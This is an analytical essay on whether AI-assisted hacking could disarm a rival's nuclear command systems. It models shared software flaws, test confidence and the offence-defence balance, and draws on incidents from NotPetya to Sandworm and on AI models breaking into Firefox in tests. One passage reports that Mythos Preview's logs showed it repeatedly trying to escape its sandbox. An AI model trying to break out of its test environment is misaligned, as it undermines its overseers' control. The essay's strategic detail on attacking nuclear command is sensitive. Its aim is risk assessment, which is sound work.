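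Shared failure, in which several systems fail together because they have the same flaw, makes hitting many targets no harder than hitting one. In the 300-target example, an attacker with one method for all 300 systems would need that method to work 95% of the time, rather than the 99.98% needed against each system separately. The attacker would also need far fewer practice tries. At a 30% success rate per try, it needed 25 offline tries on a copy of each system, or 7,500 in all. If the 300 systems were identical, nine tries on one copy would give it a 96% chance of finding a method.

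The drawback is that the attacker can't be more confident in the strike than in the method. If there is a 10% chance that the method doesn't work, repeating it won't help. A backup method that relies on an unrelated flaw would, since if two independent methods each have a 90% chance of working, there is a 99% chance that at least one does.

At a 90% success rate per target, an average of 30 of the 300 targets survive whether or not they share a flaw, but the range of outcomes differs greatly. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, between 15 and 45 targets nearly always survive. If they all depend on one shared method, there is a 90% chance that no targets survive and a 10% chance that all 300 do.

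A leader who counts only expected deaths should prefer the shared method. If each surviving target could deliver one large warhead, 300 warheads would kill more people than 30, but far fewer than ten times as many, because the first 30 would already hit the biggest cities. Independent outcomes are better for a leader who cares most about avoiding the worst case, because they almost rule out retaliation by the whole arsenal.

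People playing leaders in war games sometimes take such gambles. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, cites a war game by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some teams held a cyber exploit against their opponent's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack. Players risk nothing, so the share among real leaders might be much lower.

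### When only some targets share a flaw

A real arsenal would fall somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose that 50 of the 100 targets share one system and each of the other 50 has its own. The attacker then needs 51 methods to work, one for the shared system and 50 for the rest. If each method has a 90% chance of working, the attacker has a 0.5% chance of disabling everything. That is about 175 times better than with 100 independent targets, but still far too low for a disarming strike. If each method has a 99% chance, the attacker's chance is 60%, compared with 37% if all 100 targets are independent and 99% if they all share one system.

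The number that matters is therefore how many different systems the attacker has to defeat. This table divides the 300 targets into equal groups, each running its own software:

| Different systems among the 300 targets | Chance of disabling all, at 90% per method | At 99% per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 300 | practically zero | 5% |

Systems can also share a flaw without running the same program. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, calls a weakness systematic when developers repeat the same mistake in many products, for example by copying code from a popular instruction site. He calls it systemic when it is in a component that many products depend on, as with the serious flaw in the Log4j software library. An outsider who counted products would miss both kinds of connection and overestimate the number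 of groups.

*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that an attacker might need only a few exploits on ordinary networks. If three or four families of software ran 90% of the world's machines, one exploit for each family would put those machines at risk. In the 300-target example, 90% coverage would still leave 30 systems untouched.

The table also assumes that a method that works at all works on every system in its group. But copies of the same software differ in version and settings, and some machines may be switched off. Suppose one method covers all 300 targets and has a 90% chance of working, but when it works it still has an independent 1% chance of missing each machine. The chance of disabling all 300 then falls from 90% to 4%. Shared software therefore helps this attacker only if the method is almost certain to reach every machine. Even a method that was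 certain to work would need to reach each one with 99.98% reliability.

### How far shared failures have spread in practice

Three large incidents give some idea of how good that reach is. Each came through a software update that the victims had reason to trust.

NotPetya was destructive malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. It entered companies' networks through an update to widely used Ukrainian accounting software and soon reached businesses around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and some firms in Russia. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. If the Russian military was responsible, it harmed companies in its own country. Maersk reportedly rebuilt its network with the help of one machine in Ghana, which had survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

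NotPetya is good evidence that one piece of malware can cripple many organisations within hours. But a military planner needs to hit a fixed list of targets, and NotPetya hit many machines that nobody had chosen and missed some inside the networks it devastated. Uncontrolled spread would also warn the rest of the world, including the state under attack.

In 2020 hackers slipped malicious code into updates for Orion, a SolarWinds product that organisations use to monitor their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2020), SolarWinds told US regulators that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a version containing the code. The code therefore reached at most just over half of Orion's customers.

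SolarWinds later estimated that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100 of its customers, and complained that the press had mistaken the 18,000 for a count of victims. SecurityWeek reported that the US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

The hackers appear to have been spies who picked the few networks they wanted, so this shouldn't be read as a success rate of under 1%. According to SolarWinds, they couldn't have reached customers who downloaded the update without installing it, or who installed it on a server with no internet access, where the code couldn't contact its operators. A nuclear command network would probably resemble those offline servers. But sabotage doesn't always require contact with an operator, as the Stuxnet attack showed.

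The hackers also kept their secret for nearly two years. They had been inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019, and the company acknowledged the attack only in December 2020. For part of that time, thousands of customers had the malicious code.

Once someone found the hackers' shared route, SolarWinds published details, notified its customers and issued repairs, which closed the route for every customer who installed them. An attacker relying on a single flaw would face the same danger from anyone who found it, including a researcher with no interest in nuclear weapons. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of someone finding and fixing the flaw, the attacker would have a 31% chance of losing it within a year.

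**CrowdStrike**, an American security company, caused the third incident by accident. It published a faulty update to its Windows software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update crashed machines that had a recent version of the software and were online between then and 05:27, according to the company's review, quoted by SC Media. It brought down about 8.5 million devices in those 78 minutes. That was under 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). An insurance firm estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion (CBS News, *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*).

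Hospitals offer the best measure of how the damage varied from place to place. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruption at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 American hospitals it checked with internet scans. The scans could detect only services visible from outside, and hospitals that didn't use CrowdStrike had no reason to be affected.

Recovery took from hours to more than a week. Of the hospital services whose recovery the researchers timed, 58% were back within six hours and about 8% were out for more than 48 hours. CrowdStrike said more than 97% of the Windows sensors across all its customers, the programs it runs on their machines, were online again by 24 July. By 29 July the figure was about 99%, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), and the company says it normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

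CrowdStrike had close to the best access an attacker could hope for, since its customers let it install updates on their machines and no one resisted. Yet the fault still missed every machine that was offline or running an older version. The repair was also easier than it would be after an attack, because CrowdStrike worked to fix the problem it had caused.

### Cutting a command system that has backups

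Backups make command and control harder to disable. A launch order can travel by several channels, so an attacker has to cut all of them to stop it. If there are five independent channels and the attacker has a 90% chance of cutting each, its chance of cutting all five is 59%. To have a 95% chance of cutting all five, it would need about a 99% chance against each one.

A flaw that several channels share would undo much of that protection. If three of the five channels depended on the same component, the attacker would need to defeat three things instead of five, and its chance of success would rise to 73%. If all five depended on it, the chance would be 90%, the same as for a single channel.

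Published descriptions of the American system suggest that it is physically quite varied. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists secure phone lines, undersea cables, airborne command posts and satellites among its means of communication. Parts of the system are simple and others are highly classified. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes two layers, a "thick line" for daily business and crises and a smaller "thin line" meant to survive an attack. An intruder who brought down the thick line would cause chaos but would not necessarily stop a launch order.

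It is harder to judge from outside how separate these channels are. Cortino and Murphy say the network uses commercial as well as government infrastructure, so two channels that look independent on a diagram might run through the same telephone company. They also report that experts frequently question whether the systems meant to survive an attack would.

The value of redundant attack warning depends on how the leadership uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the United States uses two warning sources based on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Suppose an attacker has an independent 90% chance of blinding each one. If the leadership would act on either, the attacker must blind both and has an 81% chance of success. If the leadership insists on confirmation from both, the attacker needs to blind only one and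 has a 99% chance.

Cortino and Murphy describe the underlying dilemma as the "always/never" requirement, meaning that a valid order must always get through and a weapon must never go off without one. Extra channels help valid orders get through. Requiring confirmation from two sources guards against false alarms but makes it easier for an attacker to cause delay. Still, a sensor that went dark during a crisis might itself alarm the leadership, so the attacker couldn't assume that leaders would take the silence to mean no attack was under way.

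### Are nuclear systems becoming more alike?

Almost everything public on this question concerns the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, American command systems are spread across the armed services and other parts of the defence department. Cortino and Murphy say these systems are often called a "patchwork" because the government added to them over decades without an overall design. That has made them costly to maintain, but probably also harder to bring down with one flaw.

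Much of the American nuclear command, control and communications system is old. *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that parts date from the 1960s and that General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, called the system "robust, resilient, and ancient" in 2017. Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, report that a network that carries launch orders used floppy disks and a 1970s IBM computer until recently. Its operators replaced the disks in 2019.

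Old equipment may be insecure, since its designers never had to think about modern attackers. But it is unlike the equipment an AI system would normally practise on.

Modernisation is now replacing that equipment. Dumbacher and Stoutland, who work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, examined 46 American modernisation programmes and found that 41 of them would add or upgrade digital components. Nearly half would produce equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy add that upgrades to communications will rely on "internet-like networks". The number of digital programmes isn't a measure of similarity, because 41 programmes could use 41 different designs. But there are some signs of sharing:

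- The new Columbia-class missile submarines will share software with Virginia-class attack submarines, which don't carry nuclear missiles.
- A contractor compared the new ground system for early-warning satellites to a smartphone, with an operating system on which other organisations can build applications.
- Hyten described nuclear command as "intertwined" with a new network meant to connect all the armed forces.

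A shared part has already caused trouble in the US nuclear arsenal, though not through hacking. The B61-12 bomb and an upgraded submarine warhead, the W88, used the same electrical part. It had worked in every test, but engineers doubted it would still work in 20 or 30 years. Dumbacher and Stoutland report that the problem delayed both weapons by almost two years and raised the bomb's cost by as much as $700 million.

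Digital parts also weaken Goldstein and Salib's argument that there is little to hack in the weapons themselves. MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats* reports that GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the nuclear weapons agency is increasingly building digital systems into weapons and that its work on cyber risks to specific weapons is at an early stage. A digital part with no outside connection is still hard to reach, so Goldstein and Salib's point about networks may hold even if their point about old technology doesn't.

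Modernisation could also make the system more varied for a time. Dumbacher and Stoutland point out that new command equipment has to work with both old and new weapons, so an attacker during the transition would face both generations. Newer systems are easier to repair and monitor, and American law now requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command would withstand a cyberattack. Public documents don't show whether the finished system will have more shared flaws than the mix of systems it replaces.

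The growing use of AI to write software could make shared flaws more or less common. Lohn thinks that if a few AI systems write most of the world's code, their habits and mistakes will appear throughout it. But he notes that developers could instruct an AI to vary its designs, which is much harder to organise among human programmers.

An experiment gives some support to both halves of that argument. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same program, for a hypothetical missile-defence system, and tested them on a million inputs. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131.

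Variety cut failures by about two thirds, but a planner who assumed the versions failed independently would have expected the vote to go wrong less than once in a million inputs. Many of the joint failures occurred where the instructions were difficult or ambiguous. These were wrong answers, not security holes, but *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) similarly finds that assuming varied software has independent flaws overstates the effort an attacker needs, though the assumption doesn't distort two other measures of security.

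Better AI may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. AI systems that write, defend and test a program might all overlook the same flaw. The attacker's models might also share blind spots, as models did in Irregular and Wiz's tests, so the attacker's failures against 300 targets could happen together.

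Little of the American evidence carries over to Russia or China, the rivals that an American strike would have to disarm. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) summarises a workshop of 50 specialists and finds that national command systems differ technically and operate under different political and cultural arrangements. An attacker would have to spy on its rival, rather than study its own system, to learn how many different systems the rival has and which of them share a flaw.

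## Can an attacker know in advance that the attack will work?

Even an attacker that had mapped every system its rival relies on would need reason to believe that the hacking would succeed. A method can have a very high success rate without anyone being able to know it. A leader can act only on what her planners can show her, so the evidence for a success rate matters as much as the rate.

### What a perfect score proves

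Many different true success rates could produce the same test result. As shown earlier, Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, but a model with a true rate of 78% would do the same about once in 20 tries. A planner who wants to be 95% confident can therefore conclude only that Astra's true rate is above about 78%. At 78% per target, 66 of 300 targets would survive on average.

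To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is above *r*, an attacker needs *n* successes in a row, where *r^n* is at most 0.05. The last column gives the cost of those runs at $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

| Success rate to be shown | Successes needed, with no failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 12 | $2,000 |
| 90% | 29 | $4,900 |
| 99% | 299 | $50,000 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | $500,000 |
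| 99.983% (the 300-target example) | about 17,500 | $2.9 million |

One failure raises the number of runs needed to show a 99% success rate from 299 to 473. A government could easily afford these runs and do them in parallel.

With fewer runs, the conclusion depends mostly on what the planner believed beforehand. Suppose she starts out thinking that every success rate from zero to 100% is equally likely. After 12 successes in 12 runs, she should put the chance that the next 300 attempts all succeed at 13/313, or about 4%. A colleague who starts out giving an even chance that the method never fails, and otherwise agrees with her, should put it at about 93% after the same 12 runs.

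Both starting points can be reasonable. An exploit for a known flaw in known software may work nearly every time or not at all, so an engineer can learn a lot from a few trials. An AI agent that has to find its own way through a network is less predictable, so the more cautious starting point is better for judging its record.

### The rival's network is off limits

Even 17,500 straight successes would show only that the model can beat the test network. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy argued that an attacker can't try out its malware on a rival's real command networks, because the trial might look like the start of a disarming strike. The attacker would have to practise on virtual or physical models, which he said would be "only as good as your available knowledge", and states keep their command networks secret. He sees the same difficulty in every part of a disarming strike.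 For example, nobody can rehearse an attack on all of a rival's submarines.

Nikita Lalwani asked listeners to imagine an adviser telling the president that an AI system knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not be sure enough to attack based on a capability nobody could test. The episode summary in 80000_Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, makes the stronger claim that most leaders won't attempt a disarming strike without 100% certainty.

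Requiring 100% certainty goes too far, because no military operation offers it, and a leader who already expects a nuclear war might accept much less. The argument holds if planners cannot honestly tell the president whether the chance of success is 95% or 50%.

An attacker might have good evidence that it can get into a system but almost none that it can shut the system down. It can quietly check that it has got in and can get back in, as the hackers of Volt Typhoon evidently did for years. But it can't test whether the system will go down on command without taking it down.

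Doubt about whether the practice copy matches the target limits confidence just as doubt about a shared method does. If planners are 90% sure that their copy is accurate, and the attack fails when it isn't, more practice can't make them more than 90% sure of success. With 300 separate targets and 99% confidence in each copy, the chance that all 300 copies are accurate is about 5%.

### What missile tests and Stuxnet had that this attack would lack

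Missile planners can at least test the weapon itself. The US Air Force regularly takes a Minuteman III missile out of service, fits it with an unarmed test payload and launches it from California towards a range in the Pacific. It says it has made more than 300 of these launches. Even 300 successes in a row would only just show 99% reliability, and some launches have failed.

Missile tests are imperfect rehearsals too. They don't follow the Arctic route a real attack would take, and no state has ever fired a nuclear missile at a rival's silo, so planners have to calculate that part. But rocket behaviour and the strength of concrete change little from year to year. A rival that learns of a hacking method can often block it by changing a few settings, but it can't alter the physics of a missile attack after watching a test.

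The best-known rehearsal of cyber sabotage was for Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear complex, on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. In 2012 the newspaper reported that the United States had also run tests, on centrifuges that Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme, and that the planners had first planted software to map the Iranian plant's computers and send the information back. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation.

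If those reports are right, Stuxnet shows that a state can rehearse an attack on a secret, disconnected site and have it work. But the attackers had advantages that an attacker on a nuclear command system would lack. Smugglers had sold the same centrifuge design to several countries, so working copies existed outside Iran. International inspectors had visited the plant, and a commercial supplier had made the industrial controllers. The attackers also risked less by failing, since Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Even so, the rehearsals evidently did not cover everything the worm would do, because it later spread far beyond the plant. The Times' sources blamed a programming error.

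### Could AI build a good enough copy?

AI might make rehearsal much easier. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and a good part of such work is installing, configuring and connecting software, which AI agents increasingly do well. If replicas became easy to build, an attacker could make thousands of versions that differ in the details it doesn't know about the target. It could then look for a method that works on all of them, so it wouldn't need to know which version matched the target.

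This is a good reply to Winter-Levy, but it covers only the gaps the attacker has thought of. The specialists who designed Zero Energy missed its misconfigured router, so a copy built from their stolen plans would not have included the error. That mistake helped the intruder, but other mistakes and undocumented repairs might block an attack.

The newest models may also need less rehearsal. GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way through Zero Energy every time, so it could presumably handle some differences between a copy of the target and the target itself. But that took hours of exploration, and on a live network every mistake would give the defender something to notice. If a missile is already in the air and the system the model was supposed to shut down is still running, the model can't improvise a second attempt.

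To build a useful copy, the attacker would need to know:

- what equipment and software versions the target uses, and how its operators have configured them
- how the parts connect, including links that nobody wrote down
- which backups exist and what sets them off
- what the people on duty would do if a screen went blank.

Manuals, contracts and stolen files might supply much of the technical information an attacker needs, but the software itself may be harder to get. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that outside attackers generally have no code to study when a program exists for only one organisation. The essay is about programs that AI writes to order, but the same holds for a state's custom-built command software.

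People's habits are probably the hardest thing to copy, and AI can't simulate an emergency procedure that the attacker has never heard of. If 20 separate facts about a system matter and the attacker is 95% sure of each, the chance that the attacker is right about all 20 is only 36%.

AI could gather some of this knowledge from the inside. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* describes a test of OpenAI's models by Dragos, a company that specialises in the security of industrial sites. Starting with very little information about a simulated power station, the AI found two zero-days in the station's engineering software that would have let an intruder read the rules that decide when the circuit breakers trip. An attacker would want that sort of detail for a copy. But to collect it from a real command system, the attacker would have to break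 in, which carries the risk of detection that practising on a copy was supposed to avoid.

### How long a tested method stays good

A copy also shows the target only as it was when the copy was made. In *A Matter of Time* (2018), the political scientist Smeets argues that cyberweapons can do harm for a shorter time than other weapons. How long one lasts depends on the flaw it uses, the access it needs, the damage it is meant to do, and who the attacker and defender are. Smeets concludes that this short life benefits great powers and may help explain why states have used cyberweapons so much less than tools for spying.

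Hall and Rowe argue in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that a cyberweapon can work more than once, contrary to the common view. It may go on working until the victim has detected the attack, found the flaw, analysed the weapon and installed a repair. This helps a state that wants to hit many victims in turn, but it does little for a disarming strike, in which every method has to work on the same day, months or years after the attacker prepared it.

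Lohn notes that a defender's ordinary updates can disable an attacker's tools even if the defender doesn't know they are there. Suppose each of 300 target systems gets one update a month, and each update has a 5% chance of breaking the attacker's method. The attacker would lose about 15 targets in the first month. To be 95% confident of losing none that month, it would need each update's chance of breaking the method to be below about 1 in 5,800. The attacker also has to find out which methods have stopped working, which means going back into the targets.

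A good record of successful attacks can suddenly stop being a guide to the next one. The Russian report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into all six releases of the Firefox browser from 17 September to 26 October 2026. Each took the model between 12 and 48 hours. If the six attacks were independent trials, they would show a true success rate above 61%. But they all depended on the same previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, repaired on 27 October. GLM 5.3 might well find another way into the next release, but the six successes are no evidence that it would. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of attempts.

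Browsers, however, change every few weeks, much more often than nuclear command systems. The American system has plenty of decades-old equipment, and access to it could last for years. The short life of browser exploits therefore probably overstates how hard it is for an attacker to keep access to the oldest systems, and is a better guide to the newer, more ordinary ones.

Lohn also considers how AI would change this problem for attackers. If AI finds and repairs flaws faster, attack methods will expire sooner. But if AI also makes new methods easy to produce, attackers could create them when needed instead of keeping a stockpile, and would feel less pressure to use a weapon before it stops working. An attacker with enough computers and an up-to-date copy of the target could even test a new method thousands of times in a day or two.

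A sudden lead in AI would also leave an attacker with less evidence that its attack would work. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than other states can adapt. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens, during which an attacker's chances are best. But 80000_Hours also reports his and Lalwani's view that armed forces take much longer to test a breakthrough and build it into their plans than engineers take to make it. An attacker that struck before the window closed would therefore be relying on the capability it had tested least.

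### When the defender has AI too

Unlike an attacker, the owner of a network can test attacks on the network itself. The owner has the full documentation, and nobody will mistake its tests for an act of war. Lohn suggests that defenders could use the same AI tools as their adversaries, or similar ones, to find out how vulnerable they are.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which the new release repaired. Mozilla's team had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it knew of no kind of flaw that humans can find but the model can't. The team doesn't expect an endless supply of new flaws beyond human understanding, because software like Firefox, though complicated, is designed in parts that people can understand. It wrote that "the defects are finite" and that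 defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the team repaired 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from a usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Of the 271 that Mythos Preview found, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity. More than 100 people contributed code. The logs also showed the model repeatedly trying to escape by a route that Mozilla had already closed by changing the browser's design. One such change blocks a whole family of attacks, so a defender doesn't always have to find every flaw.

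Mozilla said then that it hadn't found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model has since found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Clubic reports that several generations of leading models had already searched the same code. So defenders still had a lot of work left half a year after the first big sweep.

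*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, by Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) of the Firefox security team, says that counts of repaired vulnerabilities are not a reliable measure of security. Firefox 159, released in October, repaired 167 vulnerabilities, but Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) warns against comparing that total with those of earlier releases, because Mozilla now lists separately some bugs that it used to group together.

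The work also takes a lot of effort. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security repairs, up from about 10% a year earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the surge in newly found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly. Operators of a nuclear command system have even more reason than a software company to worry that a repair will break something.

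### Does more searching help attack or defence?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out what should happen when both sides search harder. In their model a system has *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker looks hard enough to find *A* of them and the defender hard enough to find *D*. Any flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses is a zero-day. If neither side finds more than *N*, the attacker can expect to hold this many:

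*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 zero-days on average, because the two lists hardly overlap. The attacker's average peaks at 25, when each side finds 50. It falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), this happens because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, and a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws.

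A disarming strike needs at least one usable zero-day in every target, which moves the turning point. This table extends the model to 300 systems, each with its own flaws, assuming both sides have the same chance of finding any given flaw.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Systems with no zero-day, if each has 100 usable flaws | If each has 10 usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 117 |
| 50% | practically none | 17 |
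| 90% | 0.02 | 117 |
| 97% | 16 | 223 |
| 99% | 111 | 272 |

If each system has 100 usable flaws, the defender has to find well over 90% of them before an equally matched attacker runs short of flaws. If each has only ten, the attacker never gets into all 300 systems this way, however much both sides spend. A small, closely guarded system might well have as few as ten. Mozilla says that a single severe bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several layers, so the number of usable flaws may be much smaller than the number of bugs. But nobody outside a nuclear command system knows how many usable flaws it has.

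Ordinary software seems to be near the middle of the curve, where the attacker does best. According to Clubic, GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, of which 588 (62%) were previously unknown. All of them require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. If the 948 were a fair sample of exploitable flaws, defenders had known about only 38% of them. OpenAI reported 304 critical flaws to Linux's maintainers, with suggested repairs. Installing those repairs will move the defence along the curve.

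Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. But highly optimised tools may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but Mozilla worries that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that its bugs could then multiply as fast as AI finds them.

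The attacker may also have better AI models than the defender. Mozilla got free access to leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the operators of Russia's or China's command systems presumably would not. Open-weight models, several of the best of which are Chinese, would only partly make up for this. If an attacker found all 100 flaws in a system while its owner found and fixed only ten, the attacker would have 90 zero-days left.

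Repairs can also help an attacker against anyone slow to install them. In *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Thomas explains the "patch gap", the time between a repair becoming visible in public code and users having it. GLM 5.3 exploited that gap in Epoch AI's test. Firefox users wait days or weeks for an update, and Mozilla plans to spread out related repairs so that less is visible at once. A military network that uses outside software but checks every update for a year would leave the gap open for that year.

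Still, the attacker can't see how much of this searching its rival has done. A defender that finds and fixes a flaw in its own command system has no reason to announce it, and the fix may not be visible from outside. The attacker could hold a zero-day for each of 300 systems without knowing how many of those zero-days still work.

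## Can the effects arrive at the same moment and last long enough?

An attacker with a working method for every target would still have to use all the methods together. Every foothold has to be in place, and still hidden, when the first system goes down, because that failure may alert the defender. All the effects then have to begin within minutes of one another. Each effect also has to last until the defender can no longer use the system to retaliate, so it must either withstand repair or last until a follow-up attack arrives.

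Starting the effects together is probably the easiest part, since computers have accurate clocks. *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's 2021 study of Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, reports that the hackers spread the NotPetya malware on 22 June 2017 and activated it on all the infected machines on 27 June. But a leader in a crisis may want to strike before a preset date, or not at all. Malware that waits for an order avoids that problem, but it may have no way to receive the order on a network with no outside connection.

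How long the effects must last depends on what the attacker does next. If it only wanted to block the rival's launch order until its own land-based missiles arrived, it would need outages of about 30 minutes. If it still had to find submarines and mobile launchers, it might need days or weeks. If it used no other weapon, it would have to keep the rival's forces disabled for the whole conflict.

The quickest repair matters more than the average one. Suppose that 300 systems go down, that outages last six hours on average, and that each repair is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The first system would be working again after about 72 seconds on average, and the chance of all 300 staying down for half an hour would be practically zero. To be 95% confident that all 300 would stay down that long, the attacker would need outages averaging about four months.

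This assumption understates the attacker's chances, because many repairs take some minimum time. If every system took at least an hour to restore, all 300 would stay down for the half hour. An attacker would therefore much rather destroy equipment than disrupt it, since staff can often undo a disruption with a restart or a switch.

### Breaking in and switching off

In *The End of the Gray Zone*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) distinguish gaining access to a target from producing an effect on it, and note that each depends on its own conditions. They also argue that battlefield use requires predictable outcomes, timing that fits the rest of the operation, and the ability to repeat the attack. Spies can do without most of that. The hackers who stole personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that came to light in 2015, needed to succeed only once, and on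 no particular day.

Tests of AI models mostly measure whether the models can gain access to a system. Zero Energy ended before the model had to shut anything down, and only AISI's Cooling Tower range comes close to testing an effect.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid gives an idea of how much work the second phase can take. By Maschmeyer's reconstruction, the hackers needed about five months to reach the systems that control physical equipment and another 14 to learn how to operate them. AI might shorten both phases, but the public tests are much better evidence about getting in than about learning to operate the systems.

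Getting into every system would not be enough if the effects were unreliable. If an attacker got into all 300 systems but each effect had a 5% chance of failing or wearing off too soon, an average of 15 systems would keep working or recover too early. The chance of disabling all 300 for long enough would be about one in five million.

### What state operations have achieved

The public record contains no attempt to disable a nuclear force, but it does include operations against power grids, satellite communications and weapons programmes.

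| Operation | Apparent aim | Effect | Duration and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Slow uranium enrichment | Damage to perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Cut the power | Blackout for 230,000 people | Six hours; staff switched to manual control |
| Kyiv grid, December 2016 | Cut the power and possibly damage equipment | Loss of 203 megawatts, no lasting damage | 75 minutes; staff switched to manual control |
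| Viasat, February 2022 | Disrupt Ukrainian communications | Tens of thousands of modems offline across Europe | Weeks for users who needed a new modem |
| Ukrainian grid, April 2022 | Cut the power | No confirmed blackout | Defenders stopped the attack |
| North Korean missile tests, from 2014 | Make launches fail | Unclear | North Korea flew intercontinental missiles in 2017 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Support American bombing | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
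| Venezuela, January 2026 | Support the capture of President Maduro | Blackout in much of Caracas | Minutes for most residents, up to 36 hours for some |

Stuxnet is the usual example of hacking that destroyed machinery. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it might have wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. That set Iran back, but a disarming strike that disabled one target in nine would be a disaster for the attacker. Bahrami and colleagues note that Stuxnet didn't have to destroy particular centrifuges at a particular time. It also took five years to develop, according to forensic evidence that Maschmeyer cites.

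A group called Sandworm, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, caused the Ukrainian blackouts. The 2015 attack disconnected about 30 substations and affected less than 1% of the population. The power companies restored supply by switching to manual control. The hackers were lucky to get that far, because all the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and none had acted on it.

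Sandworm spent about 12 months longer preparing its 2016 attack than its 2015 one, and the malware could in theory have caused days of blackouts and lasting damage to equipment. The 2016 attack had a smaller effect, partly because a basic mistake meant that some of the equipment could not interpret the malware's commands. The operators had also learned from the 2015 attack what to practise, and they restored power in 75 minutes.

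In April 2022 Ukraine's government response team and the security company ESET said they had stopped another Sandworm attack on the grid. Ukrainian officials said it would have left about two million people without power. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, later reported that Sandworm had caused a blackout in October 2022 that coincided with mass missile strikes on Ukraine. It said the hackers might have developed the part that attacked the equipment in as little as two months, and it suspected that they had the capability ready weeks earlier and waited. The October blackout is good evidence that a skilled group can learn to time an effect, though it was only one attack on one part of a grid.

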